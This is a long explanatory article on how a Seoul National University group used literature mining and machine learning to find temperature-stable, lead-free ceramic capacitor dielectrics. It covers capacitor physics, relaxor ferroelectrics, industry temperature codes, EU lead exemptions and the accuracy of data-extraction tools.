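# How Seoul National University used machine learning to find heat-stable, lead-free capacitor materials

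## The study and the physics of capacitor materials

In August 2026 Seoul National University's College of Engineering announced that a group led by Ho Won Jang, a professor of materials science, had used machine learning to find new lead-free ceramics for capacitors, the components that store electric charge in phones, cars and most other electronics. The university's account, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* (2026), describes how the group extracted 1,202 records of measured properties from 448 published papers, using software that reads text, tables and graphs. The group then used a machine-learning model built on those records to narrow about 150 million possible compositions to 37 candidates. It made and measured two of them, and both combined a high dielectric constant (a measure of how much charge a material helps to store)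 with good stability at high temperature. Kwanwoo Song, a graduate student, led the research and is the first author of the paper in *Nature Communications*.

The two ceramics, SNBTS1 and SNBTS2, contain 1 and 2 mol% tin, a percentage that counts atoms rather than weight. The group compared them with a tin-free version, SNBT. They wanted a ceramic with a very high dielectric constant that hardly changes between a winter night and a hot engine bay. Neither property is rare on its own, but combining them is difficult because the mechanism that makes the constant high in the best-known capacitor material also makes it sensitive to temperature.

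### How a capacitor stores charge

The simplest capacitor consists of two metal plates with an insulator between them. A battery connected to the plates pushes electrons onto one and draws them off the other. The charge stays on the plates because it cannot cross the insulator. The amount of charge, Q, is proportional to the voltage, V, and the ratio C = Q/V is the capacitance, measured in farads.

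The charges in the insulator cannot travel through it, but the positive ones shift slightly towards the negative plate and the negative ones towards the positive plate. This shift is called polarization, and an insulator that stores energy in this way is a dielectric. The shifted charges cancel part of the field between the plates, so the battery has to supply more charge to reach the same voltage. The dielectric constant, or relative permittivity (εr), is the charge the capacitor holds with the material in place divided by the charge it would hold at the same voltage with a vacuum between the plates.

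The capacitance of one layer of area A and thickness d is ε0 εr A / d, where ε0 is the permittivity of free space, 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. At a given voltage, a larger area holds more charge, and a thinner layer produces a stronger field, which polarizes the material more.

Most small capacitors are multilayer ceramic capacitors, or MLCCs, in which many thin ceramic layers alternate with metal electrodes. Every second electrode connects to one end of the component and the rest connect to the other end, so each layer works as a capacitor of its own and the capacitances add up. For N layers the formula becomes

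C = N ε0 εr A / d.

A capacitor with 100 ceramic layers, each 1 mm² in area and 1 µm thick, has a capacitance of about 3 µF if the ceramic's dielectric constant is 3,400 (C = 100 × 8.854 × 10⁻¹² × 3,400 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ farads). The ceramic takes up a tenth of a cubic millimetre. With a vacuum in its place, the same stack would have a capacitance of less than 0.001 µF.

The formula also shows why manufacturers try to make the layers thin. If each layer in the example were half as thick, its capacitance would double, and 200 layers would fit into the same height. The total capacitance would rise fourfold, to 12 µF. But at the same voltage, the field inside each layer would also double, and an insulator starts to conduct and fails when the field exceeds its breakdown strength.

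The energy a capacitor can store depends on the voltage its material survives as well as on the dielectric constant. According to the university's account, a higher constant lets a component of the same size store more energy, which is true at a given voltage. In a dielectric whose constant does not depend on the field, the stored energy is ½CV², so doubling the voltage the material survives quadruples the energy it can store. *Electroceramics for High-Energy Density Capacitors* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces figures for commercial ceramics in which a material with a dielectric constant of 7,500 broke down at 13.2 volts per micrometre, while another with a constant of only 75 withstood 65. (The second had much thinner layers, which helps because a thin layer is less likely to contain a pore or crack.) A search for a high and stable dielectric constant is therefore a search for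 high and stable capacitance, and will not necessarily find the material that stores the most energy.

Capacitance is directly proportional to the dielectric constant, εr, so the 3 µF part drops to 1.5 µF if εr halves when the circuit heats up.

### Perovskites and the peak near 125°C

The standard material for high-capacitance MLCCs is barium titanate, BaTiO₃. Manufacturers make more than 3 trillion capacitors from it every year, according to Wang and colleagues. It is a perovskite, one of a family of crystals with the general formula ABO₃, where A is barium and B is titanium in this case. The repeating unit is roughly a cube about 0.4 nanometres across, with A ions at the corners, a smaller B ion in the middle, and an oxygen ion at the centre of each face. The six oxygens form a cage around the B ion.

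Many different ions can be substituted into the structure, provided that they roughly fit and the charges balance. Barium has a charge of +2. An equal mixture of sodium (+1) and bismuth (+3) also averages +2, and with titanium it forms another lead-free perovskite, sodium bismuth titanate. Ions on the B sites can be replaced in the same way. *Atomically chemical heterogeneity endowing dielectric ceramics with ultrahigh energy storage* describes a ceramic with bismuth, sodium and strontium on the A sites, in which magnesium (+2) and niobium (+5), in a ratio of one to two, replace up to 30% of the titanium (+4). X-ray diffraction showed a single perovskite structure at every level of substitution. Because each fraction can vary almost continuously, and several elements can vary at once, there are millions of conceivable recipes.

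At high temperature, the titanium ion in barium titanate sits, on average, in the middle of its oxygen cage. When the crystal cools below about 125°C, each cubic unit cell stretches slightly along one edge and the titanium moves off centre by roughly a hundredth of a nanometre. This separates the centres of positive and negative charge, so the crystal has a polarization even with no voltage across it. Neighbouring cells line up in the same direction to form domains, and a strong enough electric field can reverse their polarization. A material with such a spontaneous, reversible polarization is called a ferroelectric, by analogy with ferromagnets. The temperature above which the spontaneous polarization disappears is the Curie temperature.

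The dielectric constant peaks at this transition because the ions are then unusually easy to move. The argument is short in mathematical form. Slightly above the Curie temperature, the energy of the crystal per unit volume, for a polarization P in a field E, is approximately

½ a (T − T₀) P² − E P,

plus terms in higher powers of P that matter only when P is large. Here a is a positive constant and T₀ is a temperature at or just below the Curie temperature. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the ions back to the centre, and its stiffness, a(T − T₀), shrinks as the crystal cools. The crystal settles where the energy is lowest, at P = E / [a(T − T₀)]. The polarization that a given field produces, and with it the dielectric constant, therefore grows in proportion to 1/(T − T₀), a relation that physicists call the Curie–Weiss law. A crystal 10 degrees above T₀ has about five times the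 dielectric constant that it has 50 degrees above it.

The dielectric constant stops growing at the Curie temperature. Below it, the ions sit in off-centre positions that hold them more firmly, so a small voltage moves them less and the constant falls again, leaving a tall, narrow peak. In the Seoul group's comparison, barium titanate's dielectric constant changes sharply at around 125°C, while the constants of the two tin-containing ceramics stay relatively steady over a broad temperature range.

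Manufacturers usually flatten that peak by adding small amounts of other elements, which collect in the outer part of each ceramic grain. The core and the shell of the grain then respond most strongly at different temperatures, so their average response varies less with temperature. This method has limits at high temperatures. Kim, Kim and colleagues write in *Strain-engineered H(Ca1-xSrx)2Nb3O10 layered perovskite ceramics* that capacitors based on barium titanate become unstable above 120°C. That is just below the 125°C upper limit of one common industry rating.

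### How a relaxor flattens the curve

Combining materials whose peaks lie at different temperatures can flatten the curve, because one material's curve is still rising while another's is falling. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Dielectric Properties of Composite PZT Films with Distinct Phase-Transition Temperatures*, using films of lead zirconate titanate, a ferroelectric.

Relaxors achieve a similar averaging inside a single material. Their crystal sites hold a random mixture of ions that differ in size and charge, which creates local electric fields in random directions. These fields prevent the polarizations of the crystal's cells from lining up over long distances, so the material forms polar nanoregions instead of large domains. These regions are patches a few nanometres wide, each with its own direction of polarization. Wang and colleagues report that most researchers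 now attribute relaxor behaviour to how these patches respond to an alternating field. As the material cools, the patches' responses slow down at different temperatures, so the dielectric constant has a broad peak rather than the sharp peak of an ordinary ferroelectric.

Researchers measure the breadth of this change with an exponent, γ, in a modified form of the Curie–Weiss law:

1/εr − 1/εm = (T − Tm)^γ / K,

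where εm is the peak dielectric constant, Tm is the temperature of the peak and K is a constant. An ordinary ferroelectric has γ = 1, and an ideal relaxor has γ = 2. The exponent controls how rounded the top of the curve is. Consider two materials that both drop to half their peak value 100 degrees above the peak. Ten degrees above it, the one with γ = 1 has already lost 9% of its dielectric constant, and the one with γ = 2 has lost 1%.

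In *Enhancing the Energy Storage Performance of Flexible Na0.5Bi0.5TiO3-Based Relaxor Thin Films*, Xiao, Sun and Sui (2026) report that adding strontium titanate to sodium bismuth titanate raised this exponent from 1.63 to 1.84. The strontium ion has a radius of 0.1180 nanometres, compared with an average of 0.1025 for the sodium and bismuth ions it replaces, and this mismatch distorts the crystal and breaks up its long-range order. A thin film's substrate can affect its dielectric behaviour, so the figures may not carry over to a fired ceramic, but the mechanism should because it depends on the ions.

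The idea of making heat-stable capacitors from lead-free relaxors is older than the machine-learning work. Wang and colleagues report that Ogihara's group proposed using barium titanate with 30% bismuth scandate in 2009 because the mixture's dielectric constant changes very little with temperature.

Flattening the response over a wide range of temperatures tends to lower its maximum. In *Low-temperature fabrication of BTO-based relaxor ferroelectric thick films with multi-layered architecture*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a lead-free relaxor film whose dielectric constant drifted by only 39 parts per million per degree between 20 and 120°C, or about 0.4% over the whole interval. But the constant was 585, about a sixth of the value in the worked example above. Some of that shortfall probably comes from the glass they added to lower the sintering temperature. Even so, the film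 illustrates why stability alone is a poor target for a search.

### Dielectric loss

When the voltage across a capacitor alternates, the material's polarization reverses with it, and some of the electrical energy turns into heat. The share lost in each cycle is called the dielectric loss. Papers usually report it as the loss tangent, tan δ, which is the ratio of the current that produces heat to the current that charges and discharges the capacitor. Multiplying tan δ by 2π gives the energy lost per cycle as a fraction of the maximum energy stored. Zhang and colleagues' film had a tan δ of 0.033, so it would turn about a fifth of its maximum stored energy into heat in every cycle.

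A loss of that size matters little at low frequencies but a great deal at high ones. If the 3 µF capacitor had the same loss, an alternating voltage of 1 volt (root mean square, a form of average) would generate about 0.6 milliwatts of heat in its tenth of a cubic millimetre of ceramic at 1,000 cycles per second, and about 60 milliwatts at 100,000.

In a classical ferroelectric under a strong field, much of the loss comes from the reversal of whole domains, which absorbs energy that the capacitor does not return on discharge. Polar nanoregions turn more easily, which is another advantage of relaxors. Leakage, a small current that passes through the insulator, adds to the loss and generally grows as the material heats up. Sodium bismuth titanate is prone to leakage, and Xiao and colleagues added strontium titanate partly to reduce it.

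Leakage can also distort measurements of the dielectric constant. Mobile charges that pile up at grain boundaries or electrodes respond to a slowly alternating voltage much as polarization does, which can make the dielectric constant of a hot, leaky ceramic appear higher than it is. A flat or rising dielectric constant at high temperature is therefore convincing only if the loss also stays low. The Seoul group plotted the loss of both its ceramics beneath their dielectric constants.

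### From composition to prediction

Chemists can use this kind of physical reasoning to decide roughly where to look. In *Accelerated Search for BaTiO3-Based Ceramics with Large Energy Storage at Low Fields*, Yuan, Tian and colleagues (2019) began with the rule that good energy-storage ceramics should lie near the crossover between ferroelectric and relaxor behaviour on a map of composition against temperature. They found the rule limiting once several added elements varied together, so they turned to machine learning.

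A supervised machine-learning model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a material's composition, with a known answer, such as its measured dielectric constant. It adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions come close to those answers. It can then predict the answer for a composition that nobody has made, though its predictions are less reliable for compositions that differ more from the examples.

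## Choosing the target properties and avoiding lead

To search for a heat-tolerant ceramic by computer, researchers must first decide how much its dielectric constant may change and over what temperature range. Capacitor makers already specify such limits for the parts they sell, so researchers can use those.

### The temperature codes

Three-character codes from the Electronic Industries Alliance, a former American trade body, define the limits. The first letter stands for the lowest working temperature, and X means -55°C. The digit stands for the highest, where 5 means 85°C, 6 means 105°C, 7 means 125°C and 8 means 150°C. The last letter stands for the largest permitted change in capacitance, which for R is 15% in either direction. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a South Korean manufacturer, lists X5R and X7R parts alongside looser grades such as X7S, whose capacitance may change by up to 22%.

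Engineers measure the change against the value at 25°C:

ΔC / C₂₅ = (C_T − C₂₅) / C₂₅,

where C_T is the capacitance at temperature T. A hot ceramic also expands, but this alters the capacitance by only about 0.1% per 100 degrees, so nearly all of the change comes from the dielectric constant. For a material with a dielectric constant of 3,422 at 25°C, the R band runs from 0.85 × 3,422 = 2,909 to 1.15 × 3,422 = 3,935.

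| Code | Temperature range | Permitted change | Permitted dielectric constant, if 3,422 at 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X5R | -55 to 85°C | ±15% | 2,909 to 3,935 |
| X6R | -55 to 105°C | ±15% | 2,909 to 3,935 |
| X7R | -55 to 125°C | ±15% | 2,909 to 3,935 |
| X8R | -55 to 150°C | ±15% | 2,909 to 3,935 |
| X7S | -55 to 125°C | ±22% | 2,669 to 4,175 |
| Y5V | -30 to 85°C | -82% to +22% | 616 to 4,175 |

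Because X7R limits are set relative to the dielectric constant at 25°C, two ceramics with the same total variation can differ in whether they qualify. Suppose both have dielectric constants that vary between 2,900 and 3,900 from -55 to 125°C. If the first has a value of 3,400 at 25°C, its extremes are 14.7% away and it qualifies. If the second has its maximum of 3,900 at 25°C, its minimum is 26% lower and it fails. A model that predicts only the size of the variation is therefore not enough to identify X7R compositions. Researchers need predicted values at 25°C and at many other temperatures, because the dielectric constant can also go outside the limits partway through the temperature range.

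The right upper temperature limit depends on the use. Manufacturers rate their barium titanate parts up to between 125 and 175°C, according to *New High Temperature Dielectrics* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2021). *Thermodynamic stability of the tetragonal tungsten bronze "Sr2NaNb5O15"* (2026) gives X8R as the class that such parts can currently reach. Brown and colleagues want 300°C or more for power electronics beside semiconductors running at 250 to 300°C, for aircraft engine controls and for sensors in deep geothermal wells. No single ceramic has to satisfy all of these users, and a phone maker gains little from stability at 300°C.

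The Seoul group's announcement refers to "targeted performance requirements" but gives no numerical thresholds. Its comparison chart has the dielectric constant on one axis and temperature stability on the other, with the best materials towards the upper right.

### Why a high constant and a flat curve conflict

The Curie–Weiss law from the previous section explains much of the difficulty. Above the Curie temperature of an ordinary ferroelectric, εr = K / (T − T₀). Differentiating this and dividing by εr gives the fractional change per degree:

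(1/εr) dεr/dT = −1 / (T − T₀) = −εr / K.

The percentage change per degree is therefore proportional to the dielectric constant. K is roughly 150,000 degrees for barium titanate, so a dielectric constant of 3,000 falls by 2% per degree and reaches the 15% limit after about nine degrees of warming. Starting from a temperature where the constant is 300, it takes about 88 degrees of warming to reach the same limit.

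Relaxors do not follow this law near their peak, but spreading the response over many temperatures lowers the peak. Suppose, as a crude model, that every small region of a ceramic has a dielectric constant of 10,000 within a certain 20-degree window and 1,000 everywhere else. If all the windows coincide, the ceramic's dielectric constant peaks at 10,000. If they are spread evenly over the 180 degrees from -55 to 125°C, only a ninth of the regions are in their window at any given temperature, and the average is 10,000/9 + 1,000 × 8/9 = 2,000 throughout the range, a fifth of the original peak.

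Brown and colleagues measured a milder version of this trade-off. They started from strontium sodium niobate, a ferroelectric with the tungsten bronze structure, in which the oxygen cages connect differently from those in a perovskite and leave channels of several sizes for the larger ions. They chose it because its dielectric constant peaks near -15°C and again at 305°C, which keeps it high across a wide range. It still varied by ±22% between -55 and 300°C. Adding a little calcium, yttrium and zirconium reduced the variation to ±15% around a value of 1,565, from -65 to 325°C. Doubling the amount reduced the variation to ±10%, but the central value fell 16% to 1,310 and the upper end of the range dropped to 300°C.

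Which of those two ceramics is better depends on the search criteria. A search that maximizes the dielectric constant among materials within the 15% band would return the first, while one that sets the band at 10% would return the second. Someone has to either fix at least one of the limits in advance or choose by hand from a list of compromises. The limit should also be somewhat tighter than the code requires, because predictions have errors. If a model is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, a composition with a predicted change of 14% has a fair chance of exceeding 15%.

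### What a two-property target leaves out

Even a correct number copied from a paper can mislead a search. Naeem, Saleem and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Ferroelectric and Dielectric Properties of Niobium-Doped Lead-Free Piezoceramics*, report a dielectric constant of 4,450 for a mixture of sodium bismuth titanate and strontium titanate with 0.5% niobium. This is the peak value, reached at 137°C, which is outside the X7R range. Ranking materials by their reported maximum would favour the sharp peaks that the search is supposed to avoid. The lower temperature limit is just as easy to forget. Brown and colleagues mention relaxors that are stable up to about 500°C but could not carry an X code because their stable range begins well above -55°C.

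A limit on dielectric loss can narrow a material's usable temperature range. In the first of Brown and colleagues' modified ceramics, the loss tangent stayed at or below 0.025 from -60 to 290°C and rose to 0.035 at 325°C. A limit of 0.025 would cut the top 35 degrees from the range that the dielectric constant alone would allow. Such a limit also makes the search more vulnerable to errors in the data. Naeem and colleagues give the loss of their 0.5% niobium ceramic as 0.029 in the text and 0.0029 in a table, and only the table's figure would meet the limit.

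Frequency matters particularly for relaxors because their polar regions need time to turn. The peak moves to higher temperatures when the voltage alternates faster, so a curve measured at 1,000 cycles per second may have a different shape at 100,000. In *Machine learning and first-principles guided design of BaTiO3-based materials for capacitor applications*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) include stability against frequency, high permittivity and low loss among the requirements for their search.

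Many circuits also hold a capacitor at a steady voltage, called a DC bias, which usually reduces its capacitance. This follows from the energy expression in the previous section when the next term, ¼bP⁴ with b positive, is included. The field needed to produce a polarization P is then a(T − T₀)P + bP³, so each further increase in P takes a larger increase in field. For a small bias field E, the dielectric constant drops by a fraction of approximately 3bχ³E², where χ = 1/[a(T − T₀)] is very nearly proportional to the dielectric constant without bias. Because χ is cubed, a material with a higher dielectric constant loses a much larger fraction of it under bias, if b and the field are the same. Halving the dielectric constant, for example, would reduce an 8% loss to 1%.

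Murata, a Japanese capacitor maker, took the opposite approach for power electronics. Its engineers added gadolinium to barium titanate to lower its Curie temperature, so that the material spends more of its working range in the non-ferroelectric state, where the dielectric constant is lower. They expected this to preserve capacitance under bias and let the part carry larger alternating currents. They then needed to improve the temperature curve, and found that adding barium zirconate did so by leaving some ferroelectric regions in place. A search for the highest dielectric constant at zero bias would probably have discarded this material early.

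The temperature code does not cover the effects of DC bias, alternating voltage or ageing. Samsung Electro-Mechanics describes the effects of DC bias and alternating voltage as separate characteristics of its capacitors. It also warns of ageing, a gradual fall in capacitance that the heat of soldering reverses.

A material must also survive manufacture. Most MLCCs have nickel electrodes, and Brown and colleagues excluded bismuth and lead from the start because ceramics containing either element react with nickel under the conditions manufacturers use to fire the two together. However, *Thermodynamic stability* reports annealing experiments in which their own parent material, strontium sodium niobate, proved unstable below about 1,200°C, where a mixture of two other compounds has lower energy. A target based on electrical properties could not reveal this weakness. At 300°C the ions move so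 slowly that a finished part might still last for years, but the instability limits how a manufacturer can heat and cool it.

Different targets can lead to different crystals. *Machine Learning Guides New High-Permittivity Ceramic for Smaller, Temperature-Stable Capacitors* (Osama, 2026) describes a search for high permittivity with very low loss and almost no temperature dependence, a much stricter condition than 15%. The search led to a barium neodymium titanate with added bismuth and germanium, which belongs to the tungsten bronze family. Because this search and the Seoul group's had different targets, it would be unfair to compare the resulting ceramics by dielectric constant alone.

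### Where electronics still use lead

The capacitors in a phone normally have a dielectric of barium titanate, which contains no lead. Lead-based ceramics are still used in more specialized parts, and a European Commission memorandum, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025), lists the main ones. Some high-voltage ceramic capacitors, mostly in power supplies and protection devices, have dielectrics that are 0.1 to 60% lead by weight. Lead is also common in piezoelectric parts, which turn vibration into electric charge or a voltage into movement, and in certain thermistors, which are resistors whose resistance rises steeply when they get hot.

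The usual piezoelectric ceramic is lead zirconate titanate, or PZT. A typical composition, with about equal amounts of zirconium and titanium, is around 64% lead by weight, calculated from atomic masses. Naeem and colleagues attribute PZT's dominance to easy fabrication, low cost, good electrical properties and a Curie temperature of 390°C. Barium titanate loses its spontaneous polarization, and therefore its piezoelectric response, at a temperature more than 250°C lower. *Brief Review of Lead-Free Piezoelectric Ceramics for High-Power Applications*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, also identifies the low Curie temperature as the limitation of barium titanate ceramics with otherwise excellent piezoelectric properties.

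Lead is useful largely because of a pair of outer electrons that take no part in ordinary ionic bonding. In a perovskite, this pair shifts to one side of the lead ion and strengthens the ion's bonds with some of the surrounding oxygens, which pulls the ion off centre. Lead on the A site therefore adds to the polarization, whereas in barium titanate most of the polarization comes from titanium on the B site. The bismuth ion, Bi³⁺, has the same outer electron pair, which is a major reason why sodium bismuth titanate is so common in lead-free research.

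Lead is toxic, especially to the developing brains of young children. Lead oxide evaporates when a ceramic is fired, so factory workers can inhale it, and lead can escape again when people burn or crudely dismantle electronic waste. An intact device poses little danger to its user. The European Commission accepts that consumers cannot normally reach the lead in these components, and cites this as a reason to keep allowing it.

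### The European rules in 2025 and 2026

The EU restricts lead in electronics through Directive 2011/65/EU, the Restriction of Hazardous Substances (RoHS) directive. The limit is 0.1% by weight in any homogeneous material, meaning one that cannot be mechanically separated into different materials, so a manufacturer cannot average the lead in a ceramic layer over a whole phone. PZT contains more than 600 times the permitted amount of lead, and companies may sell it only under the directive's exemptions.

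An exemption requires that substitution is impracticable, that substitutes are not reliable enough, or that replacing the substance would do more harm than good. In September 2025 the Commission renewed the ones for lead in ceramics, through the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2363* (2025). EU countries had to apply the new terms from 1 July 2026:

| Entry | What it covers | Expiry date in the directive |
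|---|---|---|
| 7(c)-I | Lead in glass or ceramic components, except capacitor dielectrics | 30 June 2027 |
| 7(c)-II | Lead in the dielectric ceramic of capacitors rated at 125 V AC or 250 V DC and above | 31 December 2027 |
| 7(c)-V | Lead in glass for listed uses, such as sealing and insulation | 31 December 2027 |
| 7(c)-VI | Lead in PZT piezoelectrics and in ceramics for thermistors of the kind described above | 31 December 2027 |

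The old entry 7(c)-I combined the uses that the last two entries now list separately. Companies put an estimated 550 to 750 tonnes of lead a year on the market under it. None of the four entries permits lead in the dielectric of an ordinary low-voltage capacitor.

Exemptions can outlast their expiry dates. A company can ask for a renewal up to 18 months before an exemption ends, and the exemption then remains valid until the Commission decides. The exemption for high-voltage capacitors was due to end for most equipment in July 2021, but a single request in December 2019 kept it in force until the 2025 decision. GreenSoft Technology, a firm that helps manufacturers comply with such rules, reports that new requests have already superseded many of the dates in the latest decisions. According to its *New EU RoHS Exemption Renewal Decisions published for Lead and Cadmium* (2026), the Commission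 opened a consultation in July 2026 on another draft, which covers ceramic capacitors among other uses.

The Commission chose short periods for the 2025 renewal, partly because applicants had supplied too little evidence, and warned that it would have to consider refusing the next renewal if data were still missing. A convincing lead-free alternative would weaken the applicants' case.

### What a new dielectric could replace

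In the largest market, low-voltage multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs), a ceramic like the Seoul group's would compete with barium titanate. Barium titanate already contains no lead, so the new material's advantage would have to be steadier capacitance in hot equipment. Manufacturers would weigh that against the cost of changing an established process.

High-voltage capacitors are where a new dielectric might displace lead. The Commission says substitution is already scientifically possible in some of them but not yet practicable on an industrial scale, because lead-free versions heat up under high voltage and can become unstable. A candidate would need low loss and a dependable dielectric constant in strong fields, and a temperature curve measured at a small voltage cannot establish either.

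Replacing PZT is a different problem from finding a better capacitor material. Most piezoelectric parts depend on the polarization that remains after the manufacturer aligns the domains with a strong field, while a good capacitor material should lose its polarization when the voltage is removed. Naeem and colleagues' lead-free ceramic stretches by 0.265% in a strong field, which could suit an actuator, but it retains very little polarization above 75°C. Thermistors differ even more from capacitors because they have to conduct electricity, so a better insulator would be of no use in them.

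## Collecting data from published papers

The examples for the Seoul group's model had to be ceramics whose dielectric constants someone had already measured over a range of temperatures. Computers can calculate only part of what is needed. Murata, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven analysis and visualization of dielectric properties curated from scientific literature*, divide the dielectric constant into three contributions:

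εr = ε(electronic) + ε(ionic) + ε(dipole).

The electronic part of the permittivity comes from electrons shifting around their nuclei, the ionic part from ions shifting slightly from their resting places, and the dipole part from existing polarization turning towards the field. Standard methods can calculate the electronic and ionic parts for whole databases of crystals. The dipole part is usually by far the largest in a ferroelectric, but calculating it means simulating many unit cells in motion at each temperature, so measurements are the practical source. Databases before Murata and colleagues' work gave dielectric properties at only one temperature. Curves showing how these properties change with temperature were in published papers, mostly as pictures. (Tomoki Murata, the first author, works for the capacitor maker of the same name.)

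The Seoul group extracted data from text, tables and graphs, a method researchers call multimodal literature mining. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *בינה מלאכותית סרקה 150 מיליון הרכבי חומרים*, an article on an Israeli science news site, that language models did the extracting. The university's announcement, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, does not name the models, define a record or give an error rate for the 1,202 records. A record probably describes a whole ceramic rather than a single reading, because the 448 papers yielded an average of only 2.7 records each and one temperature curve contains dozens of readings.

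### From a graph to a row in a table

Data collection starts with a keyword search, which returns many papers with no useful data. Murata and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for terms such as "dielectric property" and kept mainly to ceramics journals, but only 50 to 60% of the papers on their list had data worth collecting. They collected data from more than 5,000 papers, so they must have opened at least 8,000.

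In a useful paper, the facts about one ceramic are usually in several places. The methods section gives a general formula and the firing temperature, a table may list densities or room-temperature values, and the graph's legend may show only "x = 0.2". Software that reads only the graph can extract the curve but can't identify the ceramic.

As an illustration, imagine a paper on mixtures of sodium bismuth titanate and strontium titanate. One of its graphs shows the dielectric constant of the x = 0.2 sample against temperature in kelvin, with separate curves for 1, 10 and 100 kHz. To convert the picture to numbers, the software needs the pixel positions of two labelled marks on each axis. Suppose that on the vertical axis the mark for 0 is at pixel row 900 and the mark for 4,000 at row 100. On the horizontal axis, 200 K is at column 150 and 700 K at column 1,150. A point on the 100 kHz curve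 at column 346 and row 420 then has the values

T = 200 + 500 × (346 − 150) / (1,150 − 150) = 298 K

εr = 4,000 × (900 − 420) / (900 − 100) = 2,400.

The software repeats this along the curve. Here is the resulting row, turned on its side and cut down to one temperature:

| Field | In the imagined paper | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | (1 − x)Na₀.₅Bi₀.₅TiO₃–xSrTiO₃ in the text, x = 0.2 in the legend | Na₀.₄Bi₀.₄Sr₀.₂TiO₃ |
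| Firing | "1,150°C for 2 h" in the text | 1,150°C, 2 hours |
| Frequency | Three labelled curves | 100 kHz |
| Temperature | 298 K | 25°C |
| Dielectric constant | A point at row 420 | 2,400 |
| Loss | ε″ = 72, from a second graph | tan δ = 72 / 2,400 = 0.03 |
| Origin | Third figure | Paper 17, figure 3 |

Some papers plot loss as ε″, the part of the response that produces heat, and others plot it as the ratio tan δ, so Murata and colleagues converted all the loss values to tan δ.

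Formulas need more care than units. Many papers give the amount of an additive as a percentage without making clear whether it is by weight or by number of atoms. In barium titanate, 1% of tin oxide by weight is about 1.5 mol%. Confusing the two would cause an error of about 0.5 mol%, which is half the difference in tin content between the Seoul group's two ceramics.

In the last step, Murata and colleagues checked the data. They plotted the distribution of every property and went back to the original paper whenever a value looked abnormal or a composition's charges did not seem to balance. The imagined ceramic passes the charge test because its positive charges add up to 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 4 = 6, which matches three oxygen ions at −2 each. But it would also pass if the software had misread x as 0.02, since every mixture of these two compounds balances. The test can therefore catch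 a missing element or a garbled subscript, but not the wrong proportion of the two compounds.

### How accurate the extraction tools are

Ning, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature*, measured how often such tools make mistakes. They drew 200 papers at random from 93,391 materials science preprints and had two researchers search them for band gaps. (The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor or insulator.) The researchers found 220 values in 37 of the papers. Ning and colleagues then ran five tools on the same 200 papers, two of them with several language models, making 12 variants in all.

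ChemDataExtractor applies rules that its users write, without a large language model. BERT-PSIE uses three small models to pick out the relevant sentences, label the words and pair each material with its value. ChatExtract sends a language model a series of questions, with a reminder that its earlier answers may be wrong, so that it rechecks them. LangChain splits a paper into passages and gives the language model only those that best match the query. Kimi, an online chatbot, also retrieves passages.

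Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, and recall is the share of existing records that the tool finds. These are the results for six of the variants:

| Tool and language model | Records extracted | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDataExtractor | 47 | 20 | 43% | 9% |
| BERT-PSIE | 54 | 21 | 39% | 10% |
| ChatExtract, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 424 | 29 | 7% | 13% |
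| ChatExtract, Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 99 | 43 | 43% | 20% |
| LangChain, Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 51 | 27 | 53% | 12% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 153 | 41 | 27% | 19% |

These scores are low partly because the test was strict. It counted an error when a tool dropped the "about" from "about 1.45", and Ning and colleagues found 114 such cases. ChatExtract and the two older tools also could not read tables, which held up to 82 of the 220 records. The language models were small or old by the standards of 2026. Replacing Llama 2 with Qwen 2.5 in the same tool raised precision from 7% to 43%, so a group working with newer models should have got far better results than any in the table.

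The kinds of error are probably a better guide to the Seoul data than the percentages. Across all the variants, the most frequent mistake was to take a number from the paper that is not a band gap (461 cases). Next came materials for which the paper gives no band gap (394), incomplete descriptions of the material (294), and invented materials or values that appear nowhere in the paper (265). Equivalent errors with a paper on dielectrics would be recording a peak value as the room-temperature one, or assigning a curve to "the doped sample" without giving the amount of dopant. Such errors would pass a check that only confirms the number is in the source.

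Ning and colleagues also found that the text around a fact affects whether a tool finds it. They took a paper that gives the band gap of zinc oxide as 3.4 electronvolts and fed the LangChain variants 37 excerpts of increasing length, all containing that statement. The added irrelevant text could displace the right passage from the selection sent to the language model, and the value disappeared from the results as the excerpts grew, then came back in longer ones. Running an extraction on two differently formatted copies of a paper would therefore be an easy test, and records that appear in only one run would be worth checking.

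Their comparison excluded graphs because they judged that no tool could yet handle arbitrary image layouts reliably. Most temperature curves appear in graphs, so the comparison did not test the accuracy of the step that matters most to the Seoul group.

If 95% of the 1,202 records were correct, about 60 would be wrong. Low recall does less harm than wrong records because missing records only make the dataset smaller, unless the software tends to miss one type of material. Checking a random sample by hand gives a usable estimate of the error rate. If 100 records contain no errors, the true rate is very likely below 3%.

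### A small automatic collection and a large manual one

Murata's researchers worked with Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) to collect data on more than 20,000 samples using Starrydata2, a web system for recording points from published graphs. People marked the curves by hand with digitizing software, and several reviewers verified the data. Each sample has an identifier that links it to its paper, composition, measuring frequency, and curves of dielectric constant and loss.

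That is about 17 times as many samples as the Seoul group has records, from 11 times as many papers. The advantage of a larger dataset is clearest for properties that papers often omit. Murata and colleagues could use 17,587 values of the room-temperature dielectric constant to build and test their models, but only 9,488 of the loss and 6,491 of the temperature at which the constant peaks. If the Seoul data had the same proportions, which is a guess, around 650 of the 1,202 records would include a value for the loss.

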